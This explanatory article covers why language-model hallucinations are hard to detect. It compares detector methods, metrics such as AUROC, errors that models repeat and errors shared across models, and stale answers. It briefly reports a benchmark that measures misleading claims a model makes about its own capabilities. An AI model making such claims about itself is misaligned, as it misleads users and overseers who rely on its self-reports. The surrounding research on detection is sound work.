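# Why language-model hallucinations are hard to detect as they happen

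## What counts as a hallucination, and what can a detector see?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, its training data. Much of what it writes is accurate, but its errors tend to be just as fluent as the rest. Researchers call these plausible errors hallucinations. As Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, errors were easier to spot in earlier language models, which often produced plain nonsense.

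A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer, or one sentence of it, is to be a hallucination. The score is most useful while the model is producing its answer or just after, before a reader acts on it. There is usually no correct answer to compare with at that point, so the detector has to use indirect evidence. How much of that evidence exists depends on how the error came about.

A user attaches the annual accounts of Norvane Instruments, an invented company, to a chat and asks for a one-page briefing that takes its financial figures from the accounts and everything else from the model's general knowledge. The model writes that the chief executive is Anna Lindqvist, that the founder, Paul Moreau, is French, that revenue last year was $5.0m, and that it grew by 25%. All four statements are wrong, but they have the same tone as the correct sentences around them.

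Lindqvist ran the company when the developer collected the model's training data, but she left last spring, so her name is a stale answer, one that used to be correct. Moreau is Canadian. The model had only his surname as evidence, and the association between French surnames and French people is a spurious correlation, a statistical pattern that does not establish the fact in question. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, attribute errors of this kind to models learning correlations instead of grounded facts. One of their examples is a tendency to mention ravioli and whiskey in reply to prompts written in Arabic. The accounts give revenue as $4.2m, but the model wrote $5.0m even though the correct figure was in its context, which is context neglect. The accounts also put the previous year's revenue at $4.0m, so the true growth is 5%. The model's figure of 25% is the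 correct rise from $4.0m to $5.0m, but the $5.0m is wrong. This is an error cascade, in which a later statement is wrong because it builds on an earlier error.

These sources can combine. The $5.0m might be an old forecast that the model picked up in training. In that case, the model got the figure wrong because it used outdated knowledge and neglected the accounts, and the growth figure is wrong for the same two reasons. Lamba and colleagues sort causes by stage (data, training, and generation) but treat the stages as overlapping, since biased or incomplete training data can interact with an unstable method of choosing the next word and make the result worse than either would alone.

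### False, unsupported, or both

Broadly defined, "hallucination" covers two faults. A factuality error is a false statement about the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied text contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true. Anyone making a claim about detection has to specify which fault they mean, because a statement can have one without the other.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for hallucination, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The answer is true and unfaithful. Had the model answered "Mars", it would have been faithful and false. With the Norvane accounts added, all four combinations look like this:

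| | The supplied text supports the statement | The supplied text does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True of the world | "Revenue was $4.2m": no error | "Paris": faithfulness error only |
| False of the world | "Mars": factuality error only | "Revenue was $5.0m": both errors |

In practice, people argue most about the top right cell, because it also includes statements that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but isn't in the reference text. Whether a detector should flag such an addition depends on the task. In a summary of a patient's medical record, the addition is a fault even if it is true, because a doctor will assume that it came from the record. In the Norvane briefing, the user asked for general knowledge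 alongside the figures, so a true remark about the company's history is welcome, and the sentence about Moreau's nationality isn't shown to be false just because the accounts don't mention it.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" add to the confusion because researchers define them differently, so "factuality" and "faithfulness" are safer. For Alansari and Luqman, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, and an extrinsic one adds material that nobody can verify from it. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for any inconsistency with the input, including additions, and "extrinsic" only for inconsistency with the training data. The 1797 detail is extrinsic under the first definition but intrinsic under the second if the task was to stick to the text.

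### The definition sets the task

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues go further and remove factuality from the definition. A model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or with the input, and content that any part of the training data supports does not count. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. By late 2024 the right answer was Paris, so the model's answer fails a factuality test, but it is not a hallucination under their definition.

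They draw the line there for two reasons. Judging truth requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes disputed, whereas consistency with what the model was given can, at least in principle, be judged without one. The remedies also differ. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, while fetching fresh documents adds knowledge.

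The distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, but it is much less useful to a detector. Few people outside the developer can search a commercial model's training data. "Any part" is also a generous standard, since a false claim would not count as a hallucination if even one careless web page in that data supported it. Bang and colleagues themselves have to use substitutes for searching the training data. They draw questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and they ask about things that do not exist, where no training text could support an answer.

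The two standards disagree on the Norvane briefing. A factuality test counts all four statements as errors. The Lindqvist sentence names the wrong chief executive, but it is not a hallucination under HalluLens because it matches the training data. The Moreau sentence is a hallucination under HalluLens only if no page in the training data described him as French, which nobody reading the briefing could establish. The revenue and growth figures fail both standards because they conflict with the accounts. A reader deciding whether to trust the briefing needs the factuality standard for the first two sentences.

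### What the detector receives

A detector is a function *s*(*x*, *c*, *a*) that takes a question *x*, any supplied text *c* and an answer *a*, and returns a number that is higher when the answer is more suspect. Whoever deploys the detector picks a threshold *t*, and the system warns the reader or holds the answer back whenever *s* exceeds *t*. Each answer has a label *y*, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Researchers obtain *y* by comparing the answer with a reference answer, or by having people or another model judge it, and then use it to grade the detector. The detector receives neither the label nor the reference answer for the answer it is scoring, though some detectors learn beforehand from other answers that have been labelled.

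Often *a* is a single sentence or claim, because one score for the whole Norvane page would average over correct and incorrect sentences and be of little use to a reader.

Detectors differ in how much of the model they have access to:

- Black-box access means text only. The detector has the question and the answer, and it can usually put the question to the model again and compare the replies.
- Gray-box access adds token probabilities. A token is a word or word fragment, and for each one the model computes how likely it was to come next.
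- White-box access adds internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to each token.

A customer using a commercial model over the internet has black-box access and, with some providers, part of the gray-box information. Developers of a model, and anyone running an open model on their own machines, have all the gray-box information. Suppose that after "Paul Moreau is" the model gives "French" a probability of 90%. A black-box detector receives only the word, while a gray-box detector also receives the 90%. That number is the model's estimate of how likely the word is to come next, not a measure of how often such claims are true, so detectors that use it have to assume some link between the two.

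Access to the model is separate from access to outside evidence. The text, probabilities and activations all come from the same model and depend on the same training data. A crude black-box detector that can look up the company register could catch the Lindqvist error, which a white-box detector without the register may miss.

### How researchers score a detector

The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinations that the detector catches against the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

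Suppose a detector scores five answers. Two are hallucinations, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are correct, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucination with each correct answer gives six pairs. The hallucination at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

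If the answer scoring 0.4 was the stale one about Lindqvist, the HalluLens rule would not count it as a hallucination. The only hallucination left would score 0.9, higher than the other four answers, and the AUROC would rise to 1 even though the detector and its scores had not changed. An AUROC therefore means little without the rule used to label the answers, and AUROCs from papers with different rules are not comparable.

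### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for 2026 models vary as much with the definition as with the model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra, the company's flagship, scores 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 12.2%. These scores probably measure misleading claims that the model makes about its own capabilities rather than factual errors in general, since they appear among the alignment results and the accompanying text describes a test of such claims. For errors about the world, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual mistake. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors from Astra than from Sol on these conversations, but warns that the absolute rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the test includes only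 cases where an earlier model was reported to have made a mistake.

Faithfulness rates come from a different procedure. Vectara, a software company that maintains a hallucination leaderboard, gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarize and runs its own detector on the summaries. The detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination, so the resulting rate includes the detector's mistakes.

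The clearest current figures for factuality come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy. A model may decline to answer without penalty. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

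That can be very different from the share of questions a model gets wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model got 22% of questions wrong, and the other 10% were neither right nor wrong. Carbon's shares can be calculated from its net score of 54 and its 11% rate.

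| Share (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial or declined, of all questions | about 10% | about 37% |
| Wrong, of all responses that were not correct | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, of answers either right or wrong | about 24% | about 7% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also guesses far more often when it doesn't have the answer. The last row matters most for a detector because it approximates the mix of right and wrong answers the detector would have to sort. A detector might catch 80% of wrong answers and also flag 20% of correct ones. If it performed equally well on both models, which is a generous assumption, it would flag about 20 wrong and 15 correct answers in every hundred from Fable, so a little over half of its warnings would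 be justified. In every hundred from Carbon, it would flag about 6 wrong and 19 correct answers, so about three out of four warnings would be false alarms. The AUROC could still be identical for both models.

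## How do detectors work, and what does each one assume?

Most detectors belong to one of five families. The first scores an answer by the probability of its words. The second compares the answer with other answers to the same question. The third asks the model whether the answer is true. The fourth uses the model's internal activations, and the fifth compares the answer with outside documents. None of them measures truth directly, so each relies on an assumption about how its measurement relates to truth. A detector fails on errors for which its assumption is wrong.

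### Token probability

The simplest detectors use numbers that the model has already computed. Suppose an answer has *n* tokens, and the model gave the *i*-th token probability *p*ᵢ in view of the question and the tokens before it. The average negative log-likelihood is

*s* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, one at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 10% adds 2.30. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from looking suspect merely because they are long. Perplexity, one of the 16 detectors that Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare in *OpenHalDet*, is the number *e* raised to the power *s*. It puts answers in the same order as *s*, so the two have the same AUROC.

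This method assumes that a model gives lower probabilities to its words when it is wrong. But probability also depends on wording. When asked for Paul Moreau's nationality, the model wrongly answers "French", a single token with a probability of 90%, for a score of 0.11. When asked what Norvane does, it correctly answers "It builds pressure sensors", with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 80% and 90%, for a score of 0.56. The correct answer's score is five times as high, which makes it look more likely to be wrong. "Builds" got only 30% because "makes" and "designs" would have worked just as well, so the probability was split among the three verbs.

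Averaging causes a different problem, because many routine tokens can hide a doubtful one. If a sentence contains one doubtful token at 10% probability, such as a year, and 19 routine tokens at 95%, its average negative log-probability is only 0.16.

### Agreement between samples

A detector can avoid the wording problem by comparing the meanings of several answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which produces its "greedy" answer. At higher temperatures, its answers can vary.

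SelfCheckGPT samples more answers to the same question and checks whether they support or contradict the original answer. It needs only black-box access. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), it assumes that factual knowledge stays stable from one sample to the next while hallucinated content varies. This is plausible. For example, if the training data stated Norvane's founding year many times, most samples will contain that year. If the data never stated it, several years may be about equally probable, and the samples will vary.

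Semantic entropy turns the scatter into a number. The detector samples answers, then sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "Founded in 1987" and "It dates from 1987" pass this test, but "It dates from the 1980s" does not, because it follows from the other two without implying them. If *q*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

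*H* = −(*q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + …)

Suppose ten samples give 1987 six times, 1989 three times and 1978 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their contributions to *H* are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which sum to about 0.90 nats. Ten samples with ten different meanings would give the maximum of ln 10, about 2.30 nats. With gray-box access, the detector can weight each sample by its probability instead of counting all samples equally.

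Semantic entropy uses these samples to give the question a single score, which is 0.90 whether the user was shown 1987 or 1978. A SelfCheckGPT-style score depends on which answer the user was shown. If the score is the share of samples that fail to support that answer, it is 0.4 for 1987 and 0.9 for 1978.

Now suppose the user asks ten times who runs Norvane, and the model wrongly names Anna Lindqvist every time. All ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, which is the lowest possible score.

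### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) gives the answer back to the model as a multiple-choice question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer and offers two options, A for true and B for false. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to A, so an answer scores 0.2 if that probability is 80%. A user with only black-box access can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

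This method assumes that a model can detect an error in an answer it has just produced. There is some reason to expect this, since judging a specific candidate is a different task from producing one. But the judgement draws on the same training data as the answer. If that data names Lindqvist as chief executive on every relevant page, the model has no basis for choosing B.

A small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives no evidence that a model's own judgement predicts correctness better than agreement between its samples. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

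### Probes on hidden states

A hidden state is the list of activations for one token at one layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state, often that of the answer's last token, and estimates whether the answer is wrong. It needs white-box access to the model and a training set of answers already labelled right or wrong.

The simplest kind of probe averages the hidden states of the true statements in the training set, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

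*θ* = mean hidden state (true) − mean hidden state (false)

The result is a direction, *θ*, in the space of hidden states. A new statement counts as more likely true the further its hidden state lies along *θ*. Tan and colleagues use a small neural network instead. They train one for each layer of the language model and keep the one with the highest AUROC on answers held back for validation.

Probes assume that hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, and that the difference looks the same on new questions as it did in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, found that the second assumption often fails. They took short statements on six topics, about half true and half false, and computed the direction *θ* for each topic in Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The cosine similarity between any two topics'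 directions would be near 1 if truth had the same pattern everywhere, and near 0 if the directions were unrelated. It was 0.25 for cities and inventions, and only 0.70 for the closest pair of topics.

A neural-network probe trained on one topic and tested on the others was right 66% of the time on average, when guessing would give about 50%. After training on plain affirmative statements, it did no better than guessing (50%) on statements built with "not", "and" or "or".

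Zhang and colleagues improved this by placing each statement inside a question about whether it was true before extracting the hidden state. Similarities between topics rose to at least 0.73, and accuracy rose to 77% across topics and 67% across sentence forms. The hidden states were also more informative than the model's reply, since comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave the right verdict only 62% of the time. The test used ready-made statements rather than the model's own answers, so the results are about separating true from false text and don't establish that hidden states reflect the model's own mistakes.

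### Checking claims against retrieved evidence

A retrieval-based detector splits the answer into short claims, searches for documents that bear on each one, and runs an entailment check, which tests whether a document supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. FActScore, a method from 2023 for grading biographies, checks the claims against Wikipedia and reports

supported claims / all claims

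Later methods such as SAFE query a search engine instead of the fixed collection, so they can cover more topics and more recent events.

Suppose a detector checks the four Norvane claims against the company register and the annual accounts. Three of the claims conflict with the documents, and the fourth is about Moreau's nationality, which the documents don't mention. The detector counts all four as unsupported, so the supported share is 0 out of 4. It would also count a true claim as unsupported if its search missed the page that confirms it.

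This approach assumes that a correct and current document exists, that the search finds it, and that the check interprets it properly. The checker is usually a language model, and Alansari and Luqman note that models often struggle to choose between what they learned in training and the contents of a retrieved source. A checker trained while Lindqvist was in charge could accept her name even when given the register.

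### Errors that the model repeats

Token probability, agreement, P(True) and probes can work only if something about the model differs when it is wrong. Tan and colleagues tested this assumption on the errors where it seemed least likely to hold. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all *k* further samples mean the same as it. If any sample differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent.

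They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer, at a temperature of 0.5, and used two-way entailment to compare meanings. Although the definition says "every time", an error that the model repeats almost every time can also count as self-consistent. If each sample independently has a 95% chance of repeating the wrong answer, all 15 will agree in 46% of trials (0.95¹⁵). If the chance is 99%, they will all agree in 86% of trials.

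Tan and colleagues counted errors on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models made fewer errors overall, and a greater share of them were self-consistent.

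To test the detectors, they built separate sets for the two types of error, with equal numbers of errors and the same number of correct answers in each. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
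| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy drops from the best score of any training-free method to slightly worse than chance. It scored between 0.36 and 0.54 across both datasets and the four models that Tan and colleagues tested in this way. The drop is almost inevitable, because semantic entropy measures variation and they had selected these errors for their lack of it. Correct answers vary a little more, so they can look more suspect than the errors.

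The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative because they don't follow from the definition of a self-consistent error. Even a probe trained specifically on such errors from SciQ reached only 0.79. That is well above chance, so the hidden states still contain some evidence of the error, but those of a repeated error look more like those of a correct answer.

An overall AUROC can hide how poorly a detector does on self-consistent errors. If both types of error are compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by each type's share of the errors. Semantic entropy scores 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones, so its overall AUROC would be 0.74 if a third of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. A detector's overall AUROC can therefore fall when a larger model makes fewer errors,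 if most of the errors it eliminates are inconsistent ones.

The models in these tests date from 2024, but Ding's larger experiment provides some evidence from GPT-4.1, released in 2025. As a course assignment, 53 graduate students drew 50 samples for each of their questions. On 77% of the GPQA entries, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness for every model and prompt, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

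How reliably agreement between samples indicates a correct answer depends on the model. In a smaller check with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, Ding found that 20% of high-agreement answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were wrong, compared with 36% of those from Claude Opus 4.7, a generally more capable model.

Some of the agreement also came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions. Sampling an identical prompt fifty times cannot reveal this instability, because the options stay in the same order. Varying the prompt could expose some repeated errors, but it would do little to expose an error that does not depend on the wording, such as one that comes from a strong but misleading association in the training data.

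### A second model's probe

Tan and colleagues propose taking evidence from another model. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's hidden states. They then combine the two suspicion scores:

*s* = (1 − *λ*) × *s*(first model's probe) + *λ* × *s*(verifier's probe)

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and is set to the value that works best on validation data. The verifier only has to process the text once, without generating any.

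With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier for Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on self-consistent SciQ errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87, and from 0.73 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on TriviaQA. Across all four models and both datasets, the gain on these errors was 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones.

The improvement may occur because the verifier has different blind spots or because it has learned more science. Tan and colleagues found support for both explanations when they tried several verifiers on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent SciQ errors.

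| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

On their own, the 3-billion-parameter verifiers were slightly worse than the original probe, but adding them helped, so they must have contributed information that the first model's hidden states lacked. Llama helped more than the Qwen model of the same size, as one would expect if models from the same developer share blind spots. With the large verifiers, though, nearly all the weight went to the verifier, and the first model's probe added almost nothing. Most of that gain probably comes from checking the answer with a better-informed model.

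The result for Qwen2.5-72B is useful in practice because at *λ* = 1 the detector needs only the first model's text. A customer could in principle check a closed commercial model with a probe on an open one. But for the strongest closed models, there may be no open model with more knowledge, and the check would then depend on the two models having different blind spots.

### Do different models make the same errors?

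Tan and colleagues motivate their method by measuring how often two models repeat the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, which suggests that most repeated errors are specific to one model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

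The two findings are compatible because they have different denominators. Tan and colleagues start from every question that one model gets repeatedly wrong, including those that the other model gets right. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both get wrong. For any two models A and B,

P(B gives A's wrong answer | A is wrong) = P(B is wrong | A is wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Suppose that B is wrong on 30% of A's errors and gives the same wrong answer as A in 60% of those cases. The overlap is 18%. If B repeats that answer in every sample in only half of the overlapping cases, the overlap falls to 9%, close to the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, though the 60% is unchanged. A low overlap can therefore mean that the second model is better, without meaning that its errors are independent. How much confidence to place in the models' agreement can't be judged from the 9.6% alone,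 because it also depends on how often they agree on correct answers.

Multiple choice also inflates the overlap, because there are only a few wrong options and question writers make some of them tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question on its test wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

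But models also share errors when they are not choosing from a list of answers. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied code in the programming language Rust that referred to things that do not exist. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that gaps in the training data lead models to similar confusions about modules, while the other inventions depend more on the context.

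Numerical estimates allow a direct comparison between asking one model again and asking another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unknown quantities, known as Fermi estimates. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. If *n* estimates have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as

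*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 30 estimates from different models, that is 1.65. However large *n* becomes, *n*ₑ cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.1 for repeated samples of one model and 1.7 for different models. Changing models helps more than any amount of resampling, but neither comes close to 30 independent opinions. Mistakes in the answer key could create a false impression of shared error, and an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible cases. Removing them changed the average error that the models shared on each item by only about 5%.

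More capable models do not seem more independent. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree more on their errors, even across developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) extended the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, though these models picked the better of two responses rather than answering factual questions. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

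Smaller open models made more independent errors, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open one. But the open models were right only 66% of the time on average, and low accuracy can outweigh the benefit of independence. A vote of six frontier and five open models was right on 91.5% of pairs, below the 93.3% from GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested groups of models on hallucination detection itself. No group beat the best single model, which the paper attributes to correlated errors.

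The fact that a second model comes from a different company is thus weak evidence of independence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose. They collected free-text responses from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together, which indicates how many sequences of characters they share. They then subtracted the part that letter frequencies alone would explain. On ten benchmarks of other questions, they also measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer beyond what chance and tempting options would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar text. It was almost unrelated to differences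 in the meaning of the responses. The study is observational, so it doesn't show whether picking dissimilar models would improve a detector.

Agreement between models is much stronger evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers can vary widely. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared repeated samples of Qwen3-235B with a panel of four models from different developers as ways to choose among 12 candidate solutions. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, Qwen's majority answer was right 37% of the time and the panel's choice 57%. On GPQA the figures were 33% and 36%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Liu also counted how often all the models gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the AIME problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options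 per question.

The GPQA figures should be read with caution because Liu's set-up may have made the models look weaker than they are, and weak models have more opportunities to disagree. When the four models answered the questions directly, their consensus was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In Ding's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, scored 63% on 48 questions from the same benchmark. Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with Sonnet and found that they gave the same wrong answer on ten of the questions both got wrong, although there were only 14 such questions.

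*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) computes semantic entropy over the pooled answers of several models and calls the result consortium entropy. Suppose the first model names Anna Lindqvist ten times and a second, more recently trained model names her successor ten times. Each model alone has an entropy of 0, but the pooled answers split evenly into two meanings, so their entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. The detector can now flag the answer, though it can't determine which name is right. If both developers collected their training data before Lindqvist left, both models will probably name her, and the pooled entropy will also be 0.

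## How can a detector recognise an answer that used to be true?

Two models that both name Anna Lindqvist may each have learned their training data perfectly. Their answer became wrong the day she left, without any change inside either model.

### How answers go stale

A model's training data cannot teach it about events after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in that data. But an answer can also be out of date when the change came before the cutoff, because the training data often contains more old text than new. If 200 pages in the data name Lindqvist and five name her successor, the model may well answer "Lindqvist" even though the right answer was in its data.

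*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a model's knowledge can lag behind its newest training data. The study collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed several open models' perplexity on each version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model fitted versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Many of these came from web crawls, and the developers' duplicate filters had missed them.

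An effective cutoff applies to one source of text, so a model can be more current on some subjects than on others. Cheng and colleagues imagine someone asking for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022. However, they measured cutoffs only for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and a good fit to old wording does not prove that a model will give old answers. Users have few ways to check, because a model's actual cutoff is hard to determine even when the developer declares a date, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out.

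*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, and compared their answers with dated records from Wikidata, a public database. The models gave 850 answers that named a past holder when the current one had taken over after the model's cutoff. In 454 of these, the person or company named had already lost the position before the cutoff, so the cutoff alone explains fewer than half of these stale answers.

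Larger and newer models also lag behind recent changes. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on medical guidance that official bodies had reversed. All 12 were right on nearly all the reversals made years before their training. On recent reversals, accuracy was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The older and recent sets contain different questions, so part of the gap between them may reflect differences in difficulty.

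### Why the score stays the same

For a change after the cutoff, there is a simple argument that many detectors must fail. It has four premises:

1. The detector's score depends only on the question, the answer and numbers computed from the model, such as token probabilities, further samples or hidden states.
2. Neither the model nor the detector receives any information about events after a date *T*.
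3. The fact changes after *T*.
4. The question and the answer have the same wording before and after the change.

The score *s*(*x*, *c*, *a*) is therefore also the same before and after the fact changes, even though the label *y* goes from 0 to 1. (For a method that samples answers at random, the range of likely scores is the same.) So the detector gives the same result on both days at any threshold, and one of those results is wrong.

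Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 1,000 facts, once before each fact changes and once after. The 1,000 stale answers get exactly the same scores as the 1,000 correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, even if the detector catches every invented name.

If the change came before the training cutoff, the training data may contain both the old and new names, and the model may be less certain of a stale answer. Elbadry and colleagues measured token entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, and 2.93 for names that had never been right. But it gives only limited warning. A threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of the stale answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

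A newer document or a model with a later cutoff could help a detector by providing information from after *T*. Today's date would also help a little, because the detector could then work out how much time has passed since *T*.

### Which facts tend to change?

One reply to the argument is that a model can learn which kinds of facts change. A person's birthplace is permanent, while a football club may replace its coach every year or two. If the detector has today's date, it could rate answers as less reliable when enough time has passed for the facts to change.

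If an office changes hands every five years on average, at a constant rate, the probability of at least one change within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*t*/5)

where exp is the exponential function. For 18 months, this is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 26%. Suppose a model's training data is 18 months old and a user asks it about 100 offices of this kind. About 26 of its answers will be stale, but all 100 get the same score of 0.26. A threshold below 0.26 flags every answer, including the 74 correct ones, and a higher threshold flags none. The score is a good estimate of the risk, but it contains no evidence about which offices have changed hands.

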